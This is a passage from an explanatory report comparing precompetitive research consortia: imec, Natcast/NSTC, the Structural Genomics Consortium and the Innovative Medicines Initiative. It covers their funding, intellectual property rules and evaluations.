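| R2 | A partner pays imec for private research and owns the result | That partner alone |

Most results fall into R0 or R1. Imec used R1* in a programme on insulating materials for chips, where several competing equipment suppliers each had their own material. Every partner learned how such materials work in general, but only the owner of each material learned how well it performed. In the 3D programme, some partners used R2 research to adapt a shared method of connecting stacked chips for use on their own wafers.

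Secrecy about manufacturing recipes, which forced SEMATECH to change direction, is less of an obstacle at imec because a partner can keep its recipe private and still pay imec to help improve it. This makes joining easier, but it also means some of the most useful knowledge stays with one company.

By 2013 the 3D programme had 34 partners and had produced 13 patent filings and 74 scientific papers. Only 2 per cent of its money was public. Imec employed 69 per cent of the research team and the companies employed 24 per cent. The rest were doctoral students.

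### Why imec has outlasted SEMATECH

Imec's revenue rose from €6.5 million in 1984 to €300 million in 2011, while the share of operating revenue from public grants fell from more than 90 per cent to 15 per cent. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) puts its annual budget at about a billion dollars, with 75 per cent coming from industry in 2024.

The public share fell because company payments grew faster than Flanders' support. Public grants rose from about €6 million in 1984 to about €45 million in 2011, according to Leten and colleagues. SEMATECH, by contrast, never fully replaced its federal subsidy.

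Imec also keeps rights to most of the shared results and uses them as background technology for new programmes. This technology is hard to get elsewhere, which gives companies a reason to return. Selling or licensing technology directly brings in only 1 to 2 per cent of imec's revenue. SEMATECH left most such rights with its suppliers, so it had less to offer the next group of members.

Companies can also join the imec programmes they want without paying for the rest. A disagreement like the one that drove three companies out of SEMATECH might lead a company to leave one imec programme, but it could stay in another. Imec also had a wider choice of partners, since SEMATECH at first accepted only American-owned chipmakers. By 2013, 587 companies had taken part in at least one imec programme.

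Leten and colleagues had inside knowledge of these arrangements because two of the five worked at imec, and one of them, Johan Van Helleputte, had devised the affiliation programmes. Their account of the contracts is detailed, but they had an interest in crediting the contracts with imec's growth, and they do not compare imec with a similar institute that used different contracts.

### Natcast and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

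Congress told the Commerce Department to establish a research consortium called the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for the NSTC and other chip research programmes. The centre would build prototypes, train workers and invest in start-ups. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2024) recommended imec as a model for it.

The Commerce Department decided that an independent non-profit company should run the centre. A committee it had appointed chose the company's first trustees, who incorporated it as Natcast in October 2023. A former government adviser told Zhang that independence would help Natcast concentrate on long-term research and protect it from changes in annual government funding. Its planners expected it to support itself eventually.

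On 16 January 2025, days before President Trump took office, Commerce and Natcast signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. The agreement required yearly payments and limited the government's right to end it. Natcast registered 200 companies and universities as members and planned three research facilities. The largest commitment was $825 million for a site in New York where members could use extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits.

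One of Zhang's sources said that Natcast's work slowed as soon as the administration changed, because Commerce's leaders did not approve its research plans. On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared in *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) that the agreement was void from the beginning. He also complained that former Biden officials ran Natcast and that the agreement constrained later administrations. The Department of Commerce announced that its National Institute of Standards and Technology would take over the NSTC.

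The legal reason was the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets a federal agency establish a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically authorises it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the argument in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). Congress had told Commerce to create a consortium but had not mentioned a corporation. Elsewhere in the same legislation, it had expressly ordered the Energy Department to create a non-profit corporation for a different purpose.

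Private trustees had signed Natcast's papers, but the Office of Legal Counsel decided that Commerce had created it. Commerce had given the trustees a guidebook with a draft certificate of incorporation, bylaws and internal policies, and they had followed it closely. The Justice Department had earlier told the Biden administration informally that the plan was lawful, but now rejected that advice as badly reasoned. The opinion comes from the government's own lawyers, not a court.

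This objection applied less to SEMATECH because chipmakers had founded it themselves and Congress then authorised grants to it. Congress could have prevented the objection to how Commerce set up Natcast by naming a corporation in the CHIPS Act. Doing so would not have protected Natcast from an administration that disliked its plans. Commerce cancelled SRC's award, for example, without claiming that the award was illegal.

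Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already been spent on closing costs such as leases. GAO estimates that the change also wasted at least two years of planning.

In April 2026 Commerce published a charter under which it will run the NSTC itself. The charter lists the Defense and Energy Departments and the National Science Foundation as members, but in May Commerce officials said they had not yet contacted any of them about it. In August GAO reported that Commerce still had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. Commerce agreed to produce one, and GAO wants it within a year.

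The U.S. Commerce Department has used the research money to make three awards worth $900 million to individual companies in return for shares. The awards may produce useful technology, but they don't give competing companies a way to do research together.

### Relying on one public funder

Imec and Natcast both began with nearly all their money coming from one government. Flanders kept funding imec through the 8 to 10 years before its first affiliation programmes, while it built up technology that companies would pay to use. Those programmes later brought in most of imec's income. Natcast had less than two years before the US government withdrew its support. If Flanders had done the same in 1986, imec would probably have failed too.

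Natcast's founders tried to secure that time with a ten-year contract, but the contract gave them little protection once the government declared the whole agreement invalid. Funding from companies would have been more useful. SRC had worked with industry for four decades when it lost its federal award, so it could rely on other relationships, but it had expanded so much that the loss still damaged it badly. The VLSI project was less vulnerable because its members did most of the research in their own laboratories and could continue after the joint project ended.

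Cancelling a consortium can also make the next one harder to start. Companies had spent years helping to plan the NSTC, and a former Commerce official told Zhang that many people would now "just decide not to engage".

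## The Structural Genomics Consortium: shared drug research without patents

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) gives its results to everyone, including drug companies that have never paid it anything, whereas Imec licenses its shared results to the companies that pay for them. SGC scientists work out the shapes of human proteins and make tools for studying them, and they may not patent any of this work. The SGC is a charity with laboratories at universities in several countries, and in June 2026 it reported having more than 250 scientists (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2026).

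According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *How did the SGC get formed?*, Rob Cooke of GlaxoWellcome suggested the consortium to other drug companies in 1999. His inspiration was the SNP Consortium, in which ten companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for a public catalogue of variations in human DNA. Aled Edwards, the SGC's chief executive, told Donner in *A conversation with Aled Edwards* that each company was already working out protein structures on its own and that they wanted to pool the effort. The founders, who included GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the Wellcome Trust and Canadian funders, put up $95 million. In 2003 the SGC had two staff and empty laboratories.

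### Structures, probes and antibodies

Most medicines work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. A chemist who knows the protein's three-dimensional shape can design a molecule to fit it. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* puts the cost of determining a new protein structure at up to a million dollars, and claims that having the structure can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more.

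A structure shows where a molecule might bind, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Researchers need a chemical probe to investigate that. ChEMBL's *Supporting LIGAND-AI's search for ligands for understudied targets* (2026) defines probes as potent and selective small molecules that change a protein's function. If a probe blocks one protein and cancer cells die, that protein may be worth a drug programme. The drug need not be developed from the probe. The SGC also makes antibodies, which researchers use to detect a protein in cells.

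The SGC's scientists began building up their chemistry in 2004, when their funders had paid only for protein structures. Edwards says the scientists already wanted to make molecules that block proteins. They justified the work by showing that a small molecule often stabilises a protein and makes it easier to crystallise, a step in finding its structure. In 2009 they published a plan for making probes without patents. GSK then agreed to work with them on epigenetic proteins, which help control which genes are active. By 2014 each probe cost more than $2 million to make.

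| Date | Protein structures | Chemical probes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 465, against a target of 350 | None yet in the targets |
| 2011 | 692 more, against a target of 650 | First probes made |
| 2013 | 1,195 in total | 17, including related compounds |
| June 2026 | More than 4,000 | More than 200 |

Published protein totals do not quite agree. In 2014 Donner gave a figure of over 1,500, well above the total for 2013. Funding is harder to total because so many bodies have paid for separate phases and projects. Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery* reports one round of $48.9 million, when Eli Lilly and Pfizer joined. By November 2023 the SGC's work had involved more than $400 million of early-stage projects, according to UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023).

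### From a company's request to a public result

A company joins by donating €5 million. In return, it can nominate proteins for study, work on joint probe projects and place its own scientists in the SGC's laboratories. It can also nominate one board member and members of the scientific committees.

The funders' nominations go into a common list. IMMpress Magazine, a student publication, says the board screens the nominations and prefers neglected proteins for which researchers lack good tools. For the first phase, the funders gave Edwards the list, the number of structures to deliver and a deadline.

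When a company nominates a protein, a rival may guess which disease it hopes to treat. The SGC therefore acts as a trusted intermediary, combining companies' requests in a confidential list so that outsiders cannot tell who asked for what. Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, call this "mediated revealing". Companies on the board still learn something about what the others are pursuing, according to IMMpress Magazine, which thinks this reduces accidental duplication.

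Scientists at the host universities then do the research. Most academic consortia bring together professors who each have their own aims, but the SGC hires its own lead scientists and can choose projects without getting everyone to agree. Edwards said that people lose their jobs if the SGC misses its objectives. Besides money, the companies give the SGC access to their compound collections, laboratory tests and medicinal chemists' expertise, according to SCI's *Affordable drugs, faster*.

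The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) puts finished structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. Its *Open Science Policy*, last reviewed in June 2020, forbids the SGC and its scientists from patenting the results of its projects or letting a collaborator restrict their use in research. Nominations are confidential, but the SGC must announce the general aims and expected outputs of each new project at the start. It may charge for probe samples and other materials, but it must try to make them available at a reasonable cost.

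Under this policy, the precompetitive boundary is different for scientists and companies. SGC scientists must follow the policy in all their research, even on projects the SGC does not fund, unless the board approves an exception. If the board refuses, they must drop the conflicting project or leave the SGC. Companies have to follow the policy only within SGC projects. Any company, whether or not it has joined the SGC, can use a published structure to design a drug in its own laboratory and patent the drug.

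### What €5 million buys

Edwards argued that a company gets a dollar's worth of research for each dollar it spends on its own, and ten dollars' worth or more for each dollar it spends at the SGC. This is plausible, because nine companies paying €5 million each would raise €45 million, nine times what any one of them spent, even before counting public money. But this only shows that joining is better than doing the same research alone. A company gets an even better deal by paying nothing, since the SGC publishes its results.

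The best reason for a company to fund the consortium is the right to choose which protein structures it works out. The human body has more than 20,000 kinds of protein, and a company that leaves the choice to others may wait many years for the one it needs. Its rivals will receive the structure too, so the right is worth most to a company that is already preparing to work on that protein and can use the result quickly.

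Paying members also gain know-how. A chemist who spends a year in an SGC laboratory sees results before publication and learns methods that a paper may describe only briefly. Companies that only download the data may lack the expertise to make full use of it, particularly if they have never studied the relevant family of proteins.

Members can also explore risky areas cheaply. Many of the investors interviewed for RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* saw the SGC as a way to reduce the risk of entering new fields. If a family of proteins turns out to be useless for drugs, each company loses only its share of the research cost.

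### JQ1

The SGC's best-known probe is JQ1. James Bradner's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed it with SGC scientists in Oxford and published it in 2010. JQ1 blocks BRD4, a protein that helps switch genes on. In a rare cancer called NUT midline carcinoma, the gene for BRD4 has usually fused with another gene, and the resulting protein drives the tumour. JQ1 slowed the growth of these tumours in mice.

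Bradner's laboratory sent samples of JQ1 to other researchers, who tested it in many other diseases. Some found that blocking BRD4 also reduced the activity of MYC, a gene that helps drive many common cancers. That gave drug companies a much larger potential market than one rare tumour.

University of Toronto Magazine describes how the SGC, a scientist in Boston and advisers from GSK produced a cancer compound and gave it away "with no strings attached". The magazine does not name the compound, but the description fits JQ1. More than 25 companies then studied it further, and several had drugs in phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in a fairly small number of patients. Edwards estimated that the SGC had "probably shaved three years off" the usual time.

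Bradner also helped found a company, Tensha Therapeutics, to develop drugs based on JQ1. It raised $15 million, according to de Vrueh and Crommelin. The Swiss drug company Roche bought it in 2016 for $115 million and promised up to $420 million more if the drugs did well.

Nobody can check the three-year estimate, because nobody knows what would have happened without JQ1. GSK had been working on its own BRD4 inhibitor and published it in the same year, so at least one large company would have targeted this protein anyway. JQ1 probably made more difference to universities and smaller companies that had no such molecule. Companies could patent the new molecules they designed after studying JQ1. The case is therefore good evidence that a free research tool can attract commercial investment, but it offers little evidence about whether companies would develop drugs they could not patent.

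### RAND Europe's evaluation

In 2014 the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance evaluated the SGC, which had commissioned the study. *The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Morgan Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2014) describes the evaluation as independent. The team interviewed people with a stake in the consortium, counted its outputs and looked for effects on other researchers and the economy.

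The team concluded that the SGC was a viable model that appealed to investors, partly because it was more efficient than existing public or commercial research. Investors valued its results because other laboratories could reproduce them. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. Interviewees also named collaboration between universities and companies as one of the SGC's strengths more often than almost any other.

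By 2013 the SGC had published 452 peer-reviewed papers, made 98 antibodies and sent out more than 1,400 clones, which are copies of genes that laboratories use to produce proteins. It had worked with over 500 scientists and trained over 300 people.

The team had much more trouble valuing all this. It found Tensha's $15 million and, using several assumptions, estimated revenue from related products at over 60 million Canadian dollars. Another spin-out, 1DegreeBio, helped researchers find antibodies that work, and estimated that this could save $1 billion in research spending. The company was estimating its own potential, and much of the other evidence came from people who had chosen to fund or work with the SGC.

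De Vrueh and Crommelin say the evaluators could not reliably separate the SGC's contribution from that of everyone else working on the same problems. A better test might be to compare proteins on the SGC's list with similar ones that narrowly missed it, and see which attracted more research afterwards. Edwards himself said that a dozen top scientists would have published good papers with the same money. He thought the real benefit was that the SGC also supplied tools and studied proteins that other funders neglected.

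### Would patents have slowed the research?

The SGC's main argument against patents is that they cause delay. When universities exchange research materials, their technology transfer offices often negotiate over patents and their lawyers draw up agreements for each sample. Edwards says the SGC can collaborate with anyone without these steps, because its partners trust it to serve the public. *Open Access Target Validation*, a 2015 defence of the model, says the SGC has distributed tens of thousands of clones and thousands of probe samples "with hardly any transactional costs".

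No one has tested this by patenting some of the SGC's probes and leaving others free. The closest evidence comes from research on human genes. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project reached them. Celera sold access to its data under contracts that restricted copying and commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, after two years at most.

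Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced over the same period. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent. The difference was still visible in 2009, years after the data had become free to use, which suggests that even a short delay can have lasting effects. Researchers who start work on one gene develop knowledge and tools for it, and may never turn to the gene they could not use earlier.

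Bhaven Sampat and Williams reached a different result for patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). Companies tend to patent genes that already look valuable, so they compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in failed ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, so approval depends partly on chance. With either method, patents on average had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

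The two results are compatible if access matters more to research than ownership. Patenting a gene makes its sequence public, so other researchers can at least study it, whereas Celera's contracts limited what people could do with the data. If so, the SGC helps research mainly by publishing its data and sending out samples, and less by refusing to patent. It could perhaps patent a protein structure and still publish it, with little harm.

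Chemical probes may be different, because a patent on a probe can cover many similar molecules, and a drug company that could not get a licence might avoid the whole group. Neither study covers chemical compounds, so neither shows whether this happens. The no-patent rule also saves the SGC from arguing with each partner over ownership, a benefit that a comparison of patented and unpatented genes would not measure.

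### Public money and private profit

Some academics objected from the start that the SGC was "doing industry's business with the public purse", as Edwards put it. Companies complained that their money would help competitors, and he accepted that this was partly true. When he asked for funds, governments wanted to know why they should pay for something industry valued, and companies asked why they should pay for basic science.

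He answered that each kind of funder makes the other's investment more valuable. Public money reassures university scientists, many of whom would not work with a body funded only by drug companies. Company money keeps the SGC from drifting into interesting side projects, and comes with expert advice. The public also gets the results, which it would not if a government paid a company to do the work.

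The objection still has some merit. Companies help choose the proteins and can profit from the resulting drugs. Host universities may also bear part of the cost, because the SGC does not let them spend its grants on overheads such as buildings and administration. Public support is easiest to defend for proteins that no company would study alone. Edwards says the SGC spends most of its time on proteins that ordinary research grants neglect.

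The SGC also deliberately lets companies patent what they build on its results. Publishing a probe generally prevents anyone from later patenting that exact molecule, but a company can change the molecule and patent the new version. The SGC could require users to share their improvements, but companies would then have less reason to use its probes. The SGC stops long before there is a drug, so it avoids Stephen Eck's worry about who would pay for the final trials. However, *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* proposes carrying open research into clinical trials.

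### When funders leave

The SGC raises money in phases of four or five years, and any funder can leave at the end of one. The nine companies in the 2020–2025 phase were AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co, Pfizer and Takeda. GSK, where the idea began, was not among them. Neither was Novartis, which is listed as a funder in the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets* from 2010.

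The SGC also had nine company members in 2014, so it has been able to replace those that left. Unlike imec, it has no stock of licensed technology to bring companies back. A company that leaves keeps access to everything the SGC has published and will publish, and loses only its influence and its place in the laboratories. The SGC must therefore keep offering companies new research they want to shape. However, its past results remain public when a company leaves.

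### Target 2035

The SGC's current project is Target 2035, an international effort to find, by 2035, molecules that can change the function of nearly every human protein. *Target 2035*, a 2021 progress report, says the project's founders saw the lack of research tools as the main obstacle to understanding neglected proteins.

The SGC cannot produce probes for every human protein by working as it has in the past. Its own 200 or so probes and the 140 that companies and universities have donated would cover less than 2 per cent of human proteins, even if each worked on a different one. At $2 million each, probes for the rest would cost about $40 billion, a hundred times the project spending that UIDP counted in the SGC's first 20 years.

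Researchers usually begin by testing huge numbers of molecules to find a few "hits" that bind to the protein. *Protein-ligand data at scale to support machine learning* (Edwards and Owen, 2025) sets out a plan to make this step much cheaper by using computer models to find hits instead. The models need data on which molecules bind to which proteins, and the SGC says that data does not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

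The largest attempt to collect it is LIGAND-AI, a five-year project led by the SGC and Pfizer, with 18 partners in nine countries. It is part of the Innovative Health Initiative, a European programme. Partners in the programme's projects usually negotiate who owns the results, but LIGAND-AI will make its data public. Dellamonica (2026) says the partners received more than €60 million from the programme. Abcam (2026), one of the partners, gives the same figure as the project's whole budget, which is more likely because companies normally cover part of the cost of such projects. The Canadian partners have a grant of $26 million, according to the University of Toronto's *Canadian-led alliance harnesses AI and open science to advance drug discovery* (2026).

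Other supporters of the SGC's Target 2035 projects in June 2026 included the US National Institutes of Health, the Gates Foundation and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, which funds research on Parkinson's disease. In April the Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) appointed a director to help its laboratories win large grants. It is also adding sites, and the University of Melbourne joined in September.

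Scientists can now take part without paying €5 million. If a laboratory sends in a purified protein and lets the SGC share the screening data, it receives any confirmed hits for that protein. Researchers who build models can join a separate network for free and test their predictions against experiments. These contributors supply materials and skills that the SGC would otherwise have to buy, but they do not pay its staff.

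The new data may also be harder to treat as precompetitive than protein structures were. Large drug companies make their money from finished medicines, so they can share the data and still compete on the drugs they develop. A company whose main product is software for finding hits has much more to lose by sharing, because public data would help others build the same thing.

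## The Innovative Medicines Initiative: European drug research with negotiated rights

The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) let its participants patent what they discovered, which the SGC forbids, but required them to let others use the results in research. IMI was a partnership between the European Union and the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the trade association of the large drug companies. From 2008 to 2021 it funded projects in which competing companies worked with universities, small firms, patient groups and regulators. Its successor, the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), also includes makers of medical devices and other health technology.

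Each project negotiated its own contract within a set of common rules. Universities soon complained that these rules favoured the companies.

### Public cash, matched mostly in kind

The EU's money goes to universities, research institutes, small firms and patient groups. The large drug companies receive none of it, pay their own costs and match the EU's contribution, mainly by lending researchers and supplying materials and equipment. *The Innovative Medicines Initiative* (Laverty and Meulien, 2019), written by two IMI managers, puts the budget of the first phase at €2 billion and that of the second at up to €3.276 billion, with the EU providing half of each.

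The second phase did not use its whole budget. The table compares the first phase's budget with later commitments. The figures for those commitments come from the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Innovative Health Initiative* (2024), written by the consultancy Prognos.

| Programme | EU money (€ million) | Matching contributions (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| IMI, first phase (budget) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
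| IMI, second phase (commitments) | 1,452 | 1,503 |
| IHI, first three calls (provisional) | 203 | 193 |

EFPIA's companies provided €1,300 million of the matching contributions in the second phase. Charities and companies from other industries provided the rest. About 88 per cent of the total was in kind. Universities received 53 per cent of the EU's money, non-profit research organisations 23 per cent and small firms 12 per cent.

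The value of these in-kind contributions affected how much public money a project received. A company that overstated its staff costs would get no cash itself, but it could attract more publicly funded research to a subject it had chosen.

Companies chose most of the research topics. In a typical call for proposals, several companies agreed on a shared problem and said what staff and materials they would commit. IMI matched this with public money and published the topic. Universities and small firms then formed teams and competed for the work. An independent panel picked the best team, which joined the companies and wrote the full plan with them. In IMI's second phase, 16 of the 23 calls followed this pattern. In the others, companies and public partners applied together from the start.

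IMI therefore had no fixed precompetitive boundary. Its executive director said it was "not possible to define the precompetitive space because it changes over time", according to *More private than public*, a critical 2020 report by Corporate Europe Observatory. IMI's rules on ownership were much more precise.

### Who owns the results and who can use them

IMI (2007) set out the intellectual property rules for the first phase. Participants kept their background rights and listed in the project contract those the work would need. Whoever produced a result owned it, unless the participants agreed otherwise. If several produced it together and their shares could not be separated, they owned it jointly. Each co-owner could license it to others after telling the other co-owners and paying them fair compensation.

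Participants did not have to share discoveries that fell outside a project's aims and were not needed to use its results. IMI called these "sideground". A guidance note (IMI, 2010) gives the example of scientists working on one cell line who might discover a way to store other kinds of cells.

Access to the results themselves depended on who wanted them and why.

| Purpose | Who had a right to access | Terms |
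|---|---|---|
| Completing the project | Participants | Free |
| Research use | Participants and companies in the same corporate group | Free, or on fair and reasonable terms, as the project contract stated |
| Research use after the project | Anyone else | Fair and reasonable terms |
| Selling the result itself | Nobody | Whatever the owner agreed to, if anything |

"Research use" included clinical trials, work on manufacturing processes and applications to regulators as well as laboratory science, so a company could use a result at every stage of developing a drug it meant to sell. IMI treated the use of a biomarker in a clinical trial as research use, and the sale of the biomarker as a diagnostic kit as commercial use.

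Suppose a university discovers, during a project, a protein in the blood that gives early warning of liver damage. If a drug company in the project wants to measure this protein in its own trials, the university must allow it, for free or for a reasonable fee, depending on the contract. A rival company that took no part can ask for a licence after the project ends, and the university must offer one on fair and reasonable terms. But the university can refuse to let either company sell a test kit for hospitals. It can also give one firm the exclusive right to sell the kit, as long as others can still use the protein in research.

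These rules suited drug companies, which wanted the protein as a tool and would make their money from medicines. A small firm that sold such tools was in a weaker position, because drug companies were its customers and it could not refuse them a licence for research use.

The duty to share extended to background rights. If someone could not use a result without a participant's older patent, the participant had to license that patent for research use, even to outsiders. Participants could ask for an exemption before the project began, but IMI granted one only in exceptional circumstances. The duty therefore gave participants a reason to bring as little of their existing technology as possible.

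Participants also had to publish or otherwise spread their results within a year of the project's end. They gave their partners 30 days' notice before publishing, and a partner could ask for a delay of up to three months to apply for a patent.

These rules gave owners more reason to invest in a result than the SGC's rules did, but made the result harder for outsiders to use. An outsider had to find the owner, ask for a licence and agree a price. IMI told participants to consider what the technology was worth and how good the alternatives were, but two parties can easily disagree about both. Laverty and Poinot, who both worked for IMI, defend this flexibility in *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) in Collaborative Drug Development in the EU* (2014). They say that settling rights before a project starts avoids arguments afterwards.

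Drug research partnerships differ widely on patents. *IP policies in early-phase research in public-private partnerships*, by Stevens, Van Overwalle and colleagues, compared 20 of them. Ten allowed patents on results, six allowed them but preferred to put results in the public domain, three banned or limited them, and one did not address the question. Only seven defined background rights clearly. IMI's rules were more explicit than most.

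### The dispute with the universities

According to the Society for Endocrinology's *Universities shun Europe's drug initiative* (2010), *Nature* reported in July 2010 that universities wanted IMI to change its intellectual property policy and thought participation cost too much. That September the League of European Research Universities (LERU), whose 22 members included Oxford, Cambridge and Heidelberg, sent IMI's board a letter. LERU (2010) wrote, "IMI shows how a private-public partnership should not be set up."

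Its first complaint was that IMI paid universities too little. For every €100 that a university spent directly on research, IMI added €20 for overheads and paid 75 per cent of the total, so the university received €90. The EU's ordinary research programme added €60 for overheads before applying the same percentage, which would have given the university €120.

LERU also objected to the breadth of "research use". Nobody checked how companies used the results they received, so a university might never learn that research had turned into commercial use. Companies would not list their affiliates, although these had access too. LERU said that company lawyers had refused to negotiate the standard contract, and that access was almost always free, although a fair price was also an option.

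IMI also set no deadline for requesting research access. In the EU's ordinary programme, participants had one year after a project ended to request access, and then the owner could license the result exclusively. LERU argued that IMI's lack of a deadline made exclusive licences impossible. IMI's rules did allow an exclusive licence for commercial use, but a firm might pay much less for one if its competitors could still use the technology in research.

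LERU said universities had responded by contributing as little background technology as they could, and that many scientists had withdrawn before submitting a proposal, though it did not say how many. Jessop's *Can IMI Deliver Real Innovation for Europe?* reports that IMI rejected the criticism and pointed out that 155 universities and 24 small firms had taken part in projects from its first call. That showed that many universities would accept the terms, but not whether the strongest research groups were staying away. An independent panel that evaluated IMI in 2011 thought the model was sound but said IMI was taking too long to deal with the intellectual property dispute.

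IMI's guidance note of November 2010 explained that owners did not have to grant commercial access. Participants could discuss time limits among themselves, but IMI refused to let them set a deadline for outsiders. In December 2011, new IMI financial rules allowed organisations that recorded their full costs to claim all their overheads.

LERU (2013) welcomed the financial change but said it had made no real difference, because most universities did not keep their accounts that way. It also complained that nobody could maintain a mouse strain or a piece of software forever in case someone asked for it. In one project, all the participants, including the companies, had agreed to end access to some software after five years, but IMI struck out the clause.

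Laverty and Meulien later wrote that universities' early fears had proved unfounded. Companies had not blocked publication, and IMI projects had produced 4,938 papers by 2018. But LERU's letters were mainly about costs and licensing, which a count of papers does not measure. In 2017, evaluators still recommended a more flexible intellectual property policy.

Leading universities did take part in the second phase. Half of the participating universities were among the top 1 per cent of participants in the EU's whole research programme. Oxford, a LERU member, joined 38 projects, more than any other academic institution. The terms may have improved enough to attract universities, or universities may have accepted terms they disliked because they needed the money and access to companies.

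### The European Lead Factory

Licences work for results that a company is willing to disclose, but some of its most useful knowledge is valuable only while it stays secret. Two IMI projects let companies benefit from one another's secrets without seeing them.

The first was the European Lead Factory, which pooled chemical compounds from competing companies. Drug companies keep large collections of compounds and test them to find ones that act on a particular protein. A company that tests only its own collection will miss promising compounds that a rival owns. But it would not want to give rivals a full list of its compounds, because the list would reveal years of work.

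The European Lead Factory used a trusted intermediary to run the tests on the pooled library. If five companies each contributed 50,000 compounds, each could have a protein tested against 250,000, five times as many as it contributed. The intermediary needs to reveal only the few compounds that bind, so the rest stay secret.

Contributors still give something up. When one company's compound binds to a rival's protein, the rival learns about the compound and may want to develop it, so the companies have to agree beforehand on who would have the rights to it. How much each company gains depends on how different the others' compound collections are from its own.

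A later IMI project, ESCulab, set up a European Compound Collection. The European Commission's evaluation lists the collection among the resources that people outside a project could use.

### MELLODDY

The second project, MELLODDY, began in 2019 and ran for three years. It let ten drug companies train a shared prediction model without moving their data. Such models predict from a molecule's structure how it will behave, for example whether it will block a certain protein or be toxic. More data generally improves the predictions, but sharing it would reveal what a company has been working on.

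Each company's model had a shared part and a private part. The shared part turned a molecule's structure into a set of numbers. The private part used those numbers to predict the results of the company's own laboratory tests, as *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) explains.

In each round of training, each company used its own data to calculate how the shared part should change to improve its predictions. The platform then combined the changes from all ten companies and updated the shared part. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* describes this as combining the companies' gradients, the mathematical term for these changes. Engineers call the general method federated learning.

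The companies never had to hand over their molecules or test results. One company's data on toxic molecules could help another because the shared part of the model learned which features of a molecule tended to matter. During the project, members could freely use any predictions it produced, according to Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019).

The project grew well beyond its original plan. Its description on researchportal.be mentions more than 10 million molecules and a billion data points. By the end, the companies had trained the model on more than 21 million molecules, 40,000 laboratory tests and 2.6 billion data points, according to *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a scientist who joined some of the earliest discussions. The scientist also recalls that getting the project started was painful.

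*MELLODDY* (2023) reports that each of the ten companies ended up with models that were better in aggregate than those it could train alone. Some of these models classify molecules as, for example, active or inactive, while others estimate a quantity, such as how strongly a molecule acts.

An aggregate improvement can be small, and it can hide tests for which the predictions got worse. The companies compared the shared model with models that each had trained on its own data. They would not pool their data, so they could not compare the shared model with one trained on all of it, and nobody knows how much accuracy they lost by keeping the data separate. Better predictions may also save a company some laboratory work without leading to a new medicine.

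The European Lead Factory's members had to trust the organisation that held their compounds, while MELLODDY's members had to trust that the changes they sent to the platform would not reveal their underlying data. Companies got useful answers from both projects but learned little about how their rivals had arrived at them. Drug companies have since used a method similar to MELLODDY's to train models on protein structures.

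### What the evaluators could measure

Science|Business reported that an independent evaluation in 2017 found few signs that IMI had sped up drug development or brought patients better treatments. The second phase was then only about three years old, and drugs take much longer than that to develop. Small firms' participation had fallen by almost 30 per cent since the first phase. Pierre Meulien, IMI's director, called the report balanced and admitted that it was very hard to measure effects on health systems or industry and to show that IMI had caused them.

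The 2024 evaluation had much more to count. The second phase beat several of its targets by a wide margin and missed others.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs that reached a significant milestone | 50 | 439 |
| New tools and processes that companies in the projects used | 50 | 524 |
| Regulatory procedures completed | 12 | 24 |
| Projects that gave outsiders access to some of their outputs | 50% | 58.3% |
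| Projects that involved patients' or health professionals' organisations | 80% | 63.1% |
| Small firms' share of places in projects | 20% | 16.1% |
| Contributions from outside the drug industry | €300 million | €270 million |

The programme produced 439 outputs against a target of 50, so the target was probably too low. The outputs range from possible new drugs to patient databases, so the total is a poor measure of their value. Companies' use of the new tools is better evidence, because a company has little reason to adopt a tool that does not help it. But the evaluation does not report how much time or money the tools saved.

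Some projects had practical results. RAPID-COVID developed two tests that detect COVID-19 and several other respiratory infections, and both met the EU's requirements for sale. In the initiative's first phase, the eTOX project built a database from companies' old reports on the toxicity of their compounds. Laverty and Meulien say that every drug company in the project contributed reports, and that researchers used them to develop better ways to predict whether a new compound would be harmful.

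EU guidelines called for a cost-benefit analysis of IMI, but the evaluators decided they could not carry one out. Many benefits had yet to appear, and IMI's scientific, social and economic aims were hard to add together. The evaluators also knew of no similar programme to compare it with. IMI's first phase might have served as a comparison, but nobody had measured it in the same way.

The evaluators could perhaps have compared the winning teams with those that narrowly lost, since IMI's second phase received 579 eligible proposals and funded 123 projects. But that would mainly show what IMI did for universities and small firms, because in most calls the companies had already committed to the topic and would work with whichever team won. Measuring the benefit to companies would require finding out what they would have done without IMI.

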